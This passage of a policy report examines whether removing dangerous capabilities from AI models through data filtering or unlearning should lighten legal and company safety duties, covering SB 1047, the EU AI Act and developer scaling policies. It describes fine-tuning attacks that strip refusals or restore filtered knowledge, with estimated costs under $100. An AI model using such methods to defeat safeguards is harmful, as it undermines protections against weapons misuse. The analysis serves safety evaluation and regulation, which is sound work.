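For a model that has lost its knowledge, the formula needs a correction for the 25% that blind guessing earns. The corrected knowledge score is

k = (accuracy − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The table applies it to three invented models. The refusing model knows the subject but usually declines to discuss it. The unlearned and filtered models seldom refuse but know very little. All the numbers are made up for illustration.

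| Invented model | Accuracy before tampering | Compliance before | k × compliance before | Accuracy after tampering | Compliance after | k × compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | 79% | 5% | 0.036 | 79% | 95% | 0.68 |
| Unlearned | 28% | 90% | 0.036 | 70% | 95% | 0.57 |
| Filtered | 28% | 90% | 0.036 | 34% | 95% | 0.11 |

For the refusing model before tampering, k is (0.79 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 0.72, and multiplying it by 0.05 gives 0.036. The three models look equally safe before tampering. After tampering, the refusing model scores about six times as high as the filtered one, and the unlearned model loses most of its apparent advantage.

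Without the correction, the refusing model would start at 0.04 and the other two at 0.25. The other two would then look about six times as dangerous as the refusing model, even though they have almost no knowledge of the subject and it has a lot.

The correction assumes that models guess at random when they don't know the answer, so it works badly on questions that a model can answer by picking the longest option. The example also does not account for documents supplied in the prompt, which could raise the filtered model's score of 0.11 sharply. That score is useful only for comparing models tested with the same questions and the same tampering, and it does not mean an 11% chance of an attack.

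### What it costs to restore a capability

The computing cost of an attack is fairly easy to estimate:

cost = price per hour × F ÷ (3,600 × u × s)

Here *F* is the number of operations the fine-tuning needs, *s* is the chip's top speed in operations per second, and *u* is the fraction of that speed the fine-tuning achieves. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports such estimates for models of up to 3 billion weights. The researchers left viral proteins out of the training data, then fine-tuned the models on those proteins until the models matched unfiltered ones of the same size.

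The most expensive recovery took at most 24 × 10¹⁸ operations. The researchers assumed that an H100, a widely used AI chip, would run at 34% of its top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second and cost $4 an hour. That comes to about 20 hours and just under $80. The attack used less than 0.5% as many tokens as pretraining.

Larger models needed more training to recover the missing capability. They learned faster from each step but started further behind their unfiltered counterparts. The share of pretraining tokens needed also grew with size. Rathi and Radford found the opposite in language models, so extending either trend to a leading commercial model would be rash.

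The protein researchers also estimated that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, with a single fine-tuning run costing about $50. A full recovery may cost more, since O'Brien and colleagues described their models as resisting the attack throughout. But even ten times the estimated cost would deter few serious attackers.

Neither estimate includes the cost of finding the training material. This omission hardly matters for viral proteins, because most of the sequences are public, but finding the material may be the largest expense for weapons knowledge, especially for a small group that can fine-tune a model but lacks the biology expertise to choose good papers.

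With an open-weight model, only one person has to restore the dangerous capability, because they can publish the restored copy for everyone else. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), people have already fine-tuned many open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or disable their safeguards. The risk estimate for such a model therefore depends on the budget of the most capable person willing to share the result, since a typical attacker may get the restored copy for free.

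### What the attacker gains

A restored capability matters only to the extent that it lets someone do more harm than they could have done anyway. This difference is the marginal risk. A simplified version is

added harm = N × r × (p₁ − p₀) × S

where *N* is the number of people who would attempt an attack, *r* is the share of them who can restore the capability or get a restored copy, and *S* is the harm a successful attack would do. Their chance of success is *p₁* with the model and *p₀* with only a search engine and the models already available. Removal lowers *r*, and it lowers *p₁* if recovery is incomplete.

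OpenAI relied partly on this comparison before releasing gpt-oss, its open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI gave the comparison more weight than for earlier releases because it could do little to intervene once the weights were public. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful uses and compared it with existing models, including the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which it did not fine-tune. This probably overstated the risk gpt-oss added, since an attacker could have fine-tuned those open-weight models too.

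*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it only provides what is already cheap and easy to get. The paper criticizes most evaluations for still not systematically comparing models with these existing alternatives. It also warns that a comparison made at release is not enough, because later fine-tuning can further weaken a model's safeguards.

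Measuring only marginal risk can also hide a gradual increase in total risk. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the model before. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet the attacker's chance has risen by ten points. Regulators could avoid this by comparing every model to the same baseline, such as what a person can do with only a search engine.

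A developer's marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds to what is already available, may be low because it removed the dangerous capability, or only because a competitor has already released something worse. Lighter duties in the second case would reward the developer for someone else's release.

### The safety case

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation combine this kind of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable in a particular setting. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for the risk of cyberattacks. It is an inability case, meaning an argument that a model cannot do the dangerous task even without safeguards. A developer could make this kind of argument about a model whose dangerous capability has been removed, but not about one that only refuses to use it, because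 refusal is a safeguard.

The argument starts from a specific threat. In one example, a model helps someone with technical skills but no security expertise find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer then chooses tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as breaking into a practice system to find a hidden string. It sets a threshold by measuring how well non-experts and apprentices do on those tasks with only internet search to help them. Finally, it tests the model, trying hard to draw out its full ability, and shows that it stays below the threshold. The developer begins with the easiest dangerous scenario, on the reasoning that a model that fails there is unlikely to manage a harder one.

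*Safety Cases* (2024) sets a stricter condition, that the model must still fail the tasks after someone fine-tunes it to do them. Enough training can restore any removed capability, so a developer can meet this condition only up to a stated attack budget. The claim that a model meets it within that budget depends on five premises.

- The developer has identified the right hazard. Removing virology does nothing about toxins, and governments may keep some methods of attack secret.
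- The test is a good proxy for the hazard. A developer has an incentive to choose tasks its model does badly, and separate scores may miss what a model can do by combining skills.
- The attack was strong enough. A state may have better private data than the testers, such as an unpublished collection of security flaws.
- The tested model is the deployed one, with the same tools and settings.
- The result leaves a margin for future methods. People will find better ways to draw out a model's abilities, so the pass mark should be well below the level that would cause concern.

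If each of the five premises independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%. Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to claims in this way, though they treat each claim as either true or false in their own template. In practice the premises are not independent, because a developer that chose a convenient test may also have attacked its model without much effort.

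The template also requires the developer to watch for new kinds of attack and to have a plan for withdrawing the model. Developers of open-weight models cannot withdraw them, so they have to look further ahead when making their case and include a larger margin from the start.

### Eliminating a hazard or reducing a risk

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares AI safety cases with those in older industries. Safety engineers define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. They first try to eliminate the hazard. If they cannot, they make harm less likely or less severe, and a named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

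The evidence mostly supports the claim that removing a dangerous capability reduces the risk, although developers often describe removal as though it eliminated the hazard. Filters miss some documents, and fine-tuning can restore knowledge that filtering removed. If the developer keeps a version with the capability, the hazard remains on its servers. Feakins and colleagues likewise assume, in their example of weapons knowledge, that a developer cannot design the capability out completely because the pretraining data is so large.

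Whether a danger has been removed or only reduced affects what a developer may stop doing. A factory that no longer uses a toxic chemical can throw away the masks, but one that has only halved the amount still needs them. British safety regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company may stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement in safety. Under that test, a developer that has filtered its data could drop an expensive safeguard that now prevents very little harm, but would have to keep a cheap one that still helps.

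Feakins and colleagues also criticise inability cases that rely mainly on tests at deployment. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests in which it doesn't crash are only part of the evidence. For AI, this argument favours data filtering over unlearning, because a developer can document filtering from the start of training.

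### Reporting results before and after mitigation

A safety case may present only the results that support it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should publish results for the model with and without its safeguards. The results without safeguards indicate what an attacker could do after bypassing them or stealing the weights, and the results with safeguards indicate what ordinary access allows. The researchers draw different conclusions from each combination of the two results.

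| | The model reliably refuses | The model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Probably safe to host or to release openly | May be safe now, but a more capable successor needs better safeguards |
| Dangerous capability found | May be safe to host with restrictions, but not to release openly | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on WMDP's chemistry questions and 39 dangerous requests. GPT-4o answered between 70% and 75% of the questions correctly and complied with about half the requests. OpenAI's o1 scored about the same on the questions but complied with under 15% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 and scored only 55% and 45% on the questions. If the threshold for dangerous capability is 60% accuracy,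 GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards, and the Claude and Gemini models might be safe even as open-weight models. If the threshold is 80%, all four have acceptable capabilities. The researchers acknowledge that the 60% threshold was arbitrary, so the example illustrates the method but is weak evidence about the safety of those models.

Bowen and colleagues argue that testing refusals is worthwhile even after a developer has shown that its model lacks a capability, because the results show whether the safeguards would be ready for a more capable model. The same reasoning applies to a model whose lost capability might return. They also accept a practical objection, that making a copy of the model that never refuses creates a security risk.

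The meaning of "before mitigation" is unclear for removed capabilities. Bowen and colleagues define it as a model with no safety measures, which therefore refuses nothing. An unlearned model with its refusals stripped also refuses nothing, but it still has a safety measure, the unlearning itself. A model trained on filtered data may never have had an unfiltered version. A developer asking for lighter duties should therefore report results for the public model as released, for the same model with refusals stripped, and for the model after a relearning attack with a stated budget. If a version with the capability intact exists, the developer should report its results too, because they show what someone who stole it would gain.

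### What nobody can yet quantify

Testers can estimate how much computation it takes to restore a score, but not how much a higher score improves an attacker's chance of success. The protein researchers say this about their own results, and add that no benchmark yet links such scores to biological risk. Experiments in which volunteers attempt parts of an attack, with and without a model, come closer to measuring *p₁* and *p₀*. But volunteers do not have a real attacker's motives or constraints, and Goemans and colleagues regard the shortage of reliable data from such experiments as a weakness in any inability case.

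No test of a model can show how many people would attempt an attack. How removing a capability affects the wider world is also uncertain, because attackers may turn to another model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists both the added risk from open-weight models and the eventual effectiveness of their safeguards as unresolved. Severity is also a problem, because if a developer treats a harm as unlimited and admits even a tiny chance of it, multiplying probability by severity gives an unlimited risk, whatever safeguards the developer adds.

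For these reasons, Goemans and colleagues state their safety goal as "no unacceptable cyber risk" and set no numerical limit. They argue that tying test results to a numerical limit would suggest a precision that current methods lack. No existing test can support a developer's claim that its filtered model has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a catastrophe.

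## Laws that exempt models without dangerous capabilities

Two pieces of legislation, California's SB 1047 and the EU AI Act, have offered developers a way to argue that a large model should be exempt from safety duties because it isn't dangerous. California's legislature dropped the exemption before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but the EU's exemption is in force. Both seem designed for a model that turns out weaker than its training computation suggests, rather than for a strong model with one capability removed. A developer has to show that the model is free of every danger the law covers, and leaving one subject out of the training data is rarely enough.

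### The test in SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The March 2024 version required a developer to decide, before training such a model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer also had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and allow for later modifications.

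Legislators then renamed this the "limited duty exemption" and relaxed it. In the June text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a developer needed only "reasonable assurance" that the capability was absent, which did not mean full or practical certainty. The bill kept the safety margin and the allowance for modifications.

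A hazardous capability was the ability to enable any of these harms:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a person;
- any other threat to public safety of comparable severity.

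The ability counted only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. This tested marginal risk, but the March version excluded every covered model from the comparison, so a developer couldn't argue that its model added little because a rival's was already dangerous. The June version excluded only covered models without an exemption, so each exempt model could slightly raise the baseline for the next one.

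"Posttraining modification" included further training, removing safeguards, adding other software, and giving the model access to tools or data. A developer with a filtered model would therefore have had to consider what the model could do if the papers filtered out of its training data were put in its prompt. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* failed under that condition.

The bill also counted suppressed capabilities, even if they appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to demonstrate them. Most unlearned models would have failed this test because retraining quickly restores the removed knowledge. But the bill set no budget for the experts, so a regulator or court would presumably have used the word "reasonable" to set a limit.

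### How a developer could claim the exemption

A developer could claim the exemption before training if the planned model's general capability would be no greater than that of an existing comparison model. The comparison model had to be either exempt itself or a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities. This would not have helped the developer of a filtered frontier model, which would outperform such models at almost everything except the filtered subject.

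The developer could also wait until training was over and test the model, following a safety protocol it had written beforehand. These tests measured hazardous capabilities directly, so a filtered model's inability to help with a biological weapon would have been relevant evidence. But the developer would also have needed reasonable assurance that the model could not enable a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage, and none of the filtering experiments described earlier tried to remove hacking ability.

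The developer certified the claim under penalty of perjury to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division, which would review certifications and publish summaries, but no official had to approve the claim. An exemption gave no protection if the developer had overlooked foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its tests. A weakness was foreseeable if, by the time of release, it had been identified by another developer of a comparable model, the Division, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (a federal agency), or a testing organisation that the Division or the Institute cited. Academic researchers were not on the list, so a developer that tested an unlearned model only with prompts might have argued that it did not have to account for Deeb and Roger's findings until one of the listed bodies adopted them.

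### Which duties the exemption lifted

The exemption removed most of the bill's duties at once, as the table shows for the June text.

| Duty | Model without an exemption | Exempt model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Protect the weights, including from sophisticated attackers | Lifted |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut down promptly every copy under the developer's control | Lifted |
| Safety protocol | Write one, follow it, review it every year and file it with the state | Lifted |
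| Misuse safeguards | Have reasonable safeguards before release, and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remains | Lifted |
| Annual certification | Certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury | Lifted, after one certification of the exemption itself |
| Incident reporting | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Kept, but theft of the weights no longer counted as an incident |

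A developer that claimed the exemption after training had to meet the first three duties until then, so it saved nothing on security during the training run. Afterwards it was exempt from every duty, even those that had little to do with the missing capability. The law might reasonably stop requiring protection against state hackers for weights that would not help anyone build a weapon. There is more reason to keep the shutdown duty, because a developer may need to stop a model that misbehaves in a way nobody tested for.

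### Why the exemption was cut

In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that would remove the exemption. Its analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), gives two reasons.

One was that developers should assess a model before it existed, which the committee found confusing. It quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill and argued that a developer has to train a model to test it, but could not start training until it had decided whether the model was exempt. The Chamber called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would prevent companies from training frontier models at all.

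The June text does not support that conclusion. It said a developer "may" decide on the exemption before training. A developer that did not could still train the model as long as it complied with the ordinary duties, then test the finished model and claim the exemption. The Chamber had a fair point about uncertainty, because a company planning a very expensive training run would not know which duties would apply at the end, though it would have known that at worst all of them would.

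The committee's other reason was that the bill treated all models above a certain amount of computation as inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. Yet the committee accepted in the same analysis that models trained with 10²⁶ operations "may end up being completely harmless". Its answer was to let the Frontier Model Division adjust the computation threshold from 2027. That would help if all models of a given size proved safe, but it wouldn't help a developer that had made one model safer than others of the same size.

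I would put more weight on something the committee mentioned only as description, that developers certified themselves.

Each developer had a large financial interest in finding its own model exempt, no official checked that finding before release, and a wrong finding removed nearly every safeguard at once. The committee did not consider requiring an outside tester to confirm the exemption or lifting only some duties, either of which would have met much of this objection.

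The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection raised doubts about fine-tuning that also count against exempting models from which developers have removed dangerous capabilities. Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the computation that brought a model within the bill's scope. The committee questioned whether anyone could guarantee a model's safety up to that limit, since OpenAI had reported changes in its models' behaviour after fine-tuning on only 50 to 100 examples. The relearning attacks described earlier use far less computation than the bill's limit.

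The amendments also closed a loophole. The June text exempted "derivative" models from most duties and counted any copy as a derivative, even one the developer kept. A developer could have copied its own model to different hardware and treated the copy as exempt. Presumably, it could also have deleted a dangerous module from a copy and treated that copy as exempt without testing whether the deletion had worked.

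After the exemption was cut, every developer of a covered model had to write a safety protocol and assess the model's risks. The safeguards still had to be "reasonable", so a developer with good evidence that its model lacked a capability could probably have justified fewer of them, but it would have remained subject to the law.

### The exemption in the EU AI Act

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations. The developer may attach arguments that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". Unlike California's bill, the act leaves the decision to the Commission.

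The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will decide. It will base its enforcement on them, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

A developer can argue that its model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must supply actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe anything else that affects what the model can do, including the number of weights, the training techniques, the tools the model is likely to use, and "data curation and processing techniques", which clearly include data filtering. The burden of proof is on the developer, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.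 This is likely to be harder the further a model exceeds 10²⁵ operations, because the Commission takes the excess into account.

The Commission defines "high-impact" relative to the most advanced models at the time, not as a fixed level, so a model that is among the most advanced one year may not be the next. A developer could therefore win an exemption for a model with a dangerous capability if other models are now much more advanced.

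The developer can instead accept that its model has high-impact capabilities and argue that it still presents no systemic risk. However, the European Commission does not consider mitigations, whether applied or planned, suitable grounds for an exemption, because the model "still poses systemic risks" that need continued assessment. The developer can count mitigations towards its duty to reduce those risks.

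This rule makes sense for refusals and classifiers, which users can get around, but it is harder to apply to the removal of capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum classes data filtering as a mitigation, while the Commission lists data curation as evidence of capability. The guidelines do not cover cases where the same step is both a mitigation and evidence of capability.

### What an EU exemption is worth

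An exempt developer does not have to meet the duties in Article 55. It must still meet the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data.

Developers of open-weight models stand to gain more from a successful argument under Article 52. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, a developer that releases a model free of charge under a genuinely free licence can also skip the technical documentation and the documentation for companies that build on the model. Models with systemic risk don't qualify for these exemptions. A successful argument would therefore free an open-weight developer from both the systemic-risk duties and these documentation duties, but the developer could not recall the model if the argument proved wrong.

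Someone who restored the capability would probably not take on the developer's duties either. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another's model usually becomes its provider (the act's term for the party with the duties) only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The relearning attacks described earlier all use far less.

### Filtered, unlearned and sealed models

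Neither SB 1047 nor the Commission's guidelines mention models with removed or sealed capabilities, so the table is an inference from the two texts. It assumes a frontier model that has lost its knowledge of weapons biology but is still excellent at programming and most other subjects.

| Model | SB 1047, tested after training | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | Might pass on biology if experts could not restore the ability within reasonable limits, but would probably fail on hacking | Probably fails, because its general capabilities are still among the most advanced |
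| Unlearned | Probably fails on biology too, because fine-tuning restores the knowledge | Probably fails, for the same reason and because unlearning looks like a mitigation |
| Sealed, with the module deleted | Much like the filtered model, if the deletion resists fine-tuning | Probably fails, and the developer's full version may count as the same model |
| Sealed, with the module switched off | Fails, because changing a setting restores the ability | Fails, because the model still has the capability |

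The EU result depends mainly on what it means to match the most advanced models. If a model had to match them in every subject, a developer could avoid the duties by removing any one subject, and hardly any model would qualify as high-impact. The Commission is unlikely to accept that reading. If it looks at overall performance, as its emphasis on benchmarks and computation suggests, removing knowledge of weapons biology would barely change the result, and a model well behind the leaders could qualify for an exemption with nothing removed. Removal would then make a difference only in a narrow range of borderline cases.

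*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* offers a more generous reading of the exemption, linking it to a list of capabilities in the EU's code of practice for these models.

Under the interpretation in *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a developer might argue for an exemption because its model lacks particular dangerous capabilities, regardless of how capable the model is overall. But systemic risk also covers dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model, so the developer would still have to address each of them.

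The Commission's definition of a model also makes it harder for developers to qualify for an exemption through unlearning or sealing. Under the guidelines, a model begins with its large pretraining run and includes everything the developer later does to it. An unlearned version is therefore legally the same model as the version that had the knowledge, and so is a copy from which the developer has deleted a module. A developer would struggle to claim that the model lacks a capability while holding a version that has it. Developers have a stronger case if they pretrained the model on filtered data from the start, because no earlier version had the knowledge.

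Distillation is a borderline case because training the new network might count as a new pretraining run. But the Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it defines "model" broadly.

### Asking at the right time

The EU timetable also favours filtering over unlearning. Developers plan their computing needs in advance, so they often know before training starts that a model will pass the threshold. They must then notify the Commission within two weeks and present their arguments with the notification. A developer that filters its data can by then describe the filter and forecast its effect, though it cannot yet run a relearning attack. A developer that intends to use unlearning can offer only a planned mitigation, which does not count.

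This resembles the problem the Chamber of Commerce saw in SB 1047, and here too the developer can keep training. But presenting arguments does not suspend its duties. If the Commission rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when the developer learns of the decision. The Commission can reverse that decision if the facts change. Before rejecting a request, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and let it respond.

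A developer that removes a capability later has fewer options. If the Commission designated the model as presenting systemic risk by its own decision under Article 52(4), the developer can request a reassessment under Article 52(5) at least six months after the designation. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons", and successful unlearning might be one. But most large models come under the rules through the computation threshold, and Article 52 contains no equivalent procedure for them. A company that removed knowledge of weapons biology from such a model a year after notifying the Commission would have no express right to ask for a new classification.

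### No known EU decisions

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that incidents at AI companies had led to a test of the rules.

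No decision on an exemption request appears to be public. That is weak evidence that the Commission has made none, because Article 52 requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk but not its reasons for leaving a model off. Outsiders might learn of an exemption only by noticing that a very large model was missing from the list. Researchers would then have difficulty checking whether the developer's evidence included fine-tuning tests, which the guidelines do not expressly require.

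### Lighter terms in the EU code of practice

A developer that is not exempt from the systemic-risk rules may still be able to do less under them. Many developers plan to show compliance through a voluntary code, whose safety chapter is the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). One of the chapter's principles is proportionality to systemic risk. Another is that developers should consider the software a model may run with, so a company that connects a filtered model to a search engine should assess the two together.

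The code lets a developer forgo independent outside evaluators for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The earlier model must generally have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other difference that would increase the risk.

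This comparison applies to one systemic risk at a time, so it is the closest the EU rules come to reducing duties for a single removed capability. A developer whose new model knows less about biological weapons than its predecessor could perhaps drop the outside evaluation for biological weapons and keep the one for cyberattacks. However, the comparison relies on quick benchmarks, which do not show whether fine-tuning would restore an unlearned model's knowledge. A developer that knew fine-tuning would restore it would have to treat that as a difference in risk, but the outside evaluation it could skip is the most likely way to discover this.

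The code also exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little. A filtered frontier model might not qualify, because it could know less biology than an open-weight model but be far better at programming, so its weights would still be worth stealing.

### State laws in the United States

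California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, has no equivalent of the limited duty exemption. New York's RAISE Act also appears to have no exemption for models that lack dangerous capabilities. Both select models by the amount of computation used to train them.

SB 53 leaves room for lighter safeguards but lets companies set the terms. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and how it applies mitigations in response. If a model counts as less dangerous under the company's own threshold once a capability has been filtered out, the company can apply fewer safeguards and still follow its framework.

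## How developers' own policies treat removed capabilities

Under SB 53, whether a company has lighter duties after removing a capability depends largely on the wording of its own policy. Company policies are better suited to such reductions than the legal exemptions are, because they set a separate threshold for each danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, which METR lists as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An OpenAI model without bioweapons capabilities could therefore fall below the biological threshold while staying above the cybersecurity threshold.

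Whether a model falls below a policy's capability threshold depends on whether the company tests it with its safeguards on or off. A model trained to refuse looks as safe as one that lacks the knowledge if the safeguards are on. Testing with them off disregards refusals, so only removing the knowledge can bring the model below the threshold.

### Testing without the safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which is no longer in force, had the clearest rule. It required testers to assume that someone might jailbreak the model or steal its weights. They therefore had to test models without safety mechanisms, such as harmlessness training, that could hide a dangerous ability. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

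Suppose Anthropic had tested two models under this rule, one trained to refuse questions about weapons and one trained on filtered data. Fine-tuning would have removed the first model's refusals, and the model would have answered the questions and crossed the threshold. Anthropic would then have had to apply its stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. The company expected the security half of that standard alone to require 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. The filtered model would have had no hidden ability for fine-tuning to expose, so it could have stayed under the ordinary standard, ASL-2.

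Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold through "widely accessible" improvements, meaning techniques that a moderately resourced group could use. An unlearned model would probably have failed this test, because relearning attacks that cost less than $100 clearly qualify as widely accessible. The company also left a margin in case someone stole the model or modified it in the months after testing. If it could not make its case, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Any claim that a capability has been removed needs to state the attacker's budget it assumes, and version 2.2 came close to doing so.

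Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, contains no instruction to test models without safeguards. Its thresholds still describe abilities, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. But Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which tests decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that sets out the evidence on each model's capabilities and safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. Refusals and filters both count in that assessment, according to how much harm each prevents.

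Anthropic recommends that developers of models above this threshold make a strong argument that individuals and small teams could not do much more harm by using the product or by stealing the weights. Refusal training does little to support the claim about stolen weights, because a thief can fine-tune it away, but filtering might support both claims. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but does not guarantee it.

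Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to report noteworthy departures from the practices described in a Risk Report, and to try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. This rule would apply to dropping a safeguard, so Anthropic could perhaps use it to remove the weapons classifiers from a filtered model. But the company plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ASL-3 ones, which include those classifiers, and does not specify whether that plan covers a model without the dangerous ability.

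OpenAI's policy works more like Anthropic's old one. A model's capability level determines which safeguards it needs, so counting those safeguards when measuring the level would be circular. OpenAI's practice fits this reading. METR quotes OpenAI's finding that "pre-mitigation versions" of models like its web-research system, deep research, were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

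Google DeepMind's phrase "absent mitigation measures" left it unclear whether a filtered model should be judged as if it were unfiltered. Another sentence that METR quotes from version 3.0 of the company's framework, since revised, supports testing the model as it is. That sentence defines each critical level as the minimum set of capabilities a model must possess to cause severe harm in a particular way. A filtered model may lack those capabilities even if an unfiltered version would have them.

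### Comparing the model with a fixed baseline

A developer could also try to argue that its model falls below a threshold because a rival's model is more dangerous. All three companies' weapons thresholds make this difficult, because they compare the model with a baseline that stays the same when competitors release new models. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries come from the policy versions METR quoted.

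| Threshold | What the model would have to do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace scarce experts for a well-funded team developing a weapon that could do as much harm as Covid-19 | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High level for biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, first level for weapons of mass destruction | Help attackers with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm | No generative AI |

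Under these definitions, removing knowledge can lower a model's level. Competitors' conduct can't, but it can affect the safeguards that follow. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, and Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant. Either company could therefore have lighter duties for a model that is as dangerous as before.

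The benefit of removal also depends on what a developer's policy requires for models above the threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, under the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Removing the capability would have been one way to avoid a pause. Version 3.4 commits the company to delay only in certain competitive situations, for example when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic praised the new version for being clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objected that it generally set no level of assurance for the safeguards. If a company can satisfy its policy with weak safeguards, it has little reason to remove the capability.

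### The release of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data and trained the model to refuse harmful requests. It then tested what would happen if an attacker tried to undo these safeguards.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to the web, and on practice hacking exercises. Web access made the biology test much more demanding, and few developers have tested a filtered model this hard.

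The fine-tuned versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High level in both fields. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not reach High even if a capable attacker fine-tuned it, and this contributed to its decision to release the model.

An open-weight developer has almost no way to satisfy a policy of this kind except to show that its model is below the capability threshold. Anthropic conceded in a footnote to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that a model might be unable to pass the policy's ASL-3 misuse tests once the weights were public. A developer that can't show its model is below the threshold has to keep the weights private.

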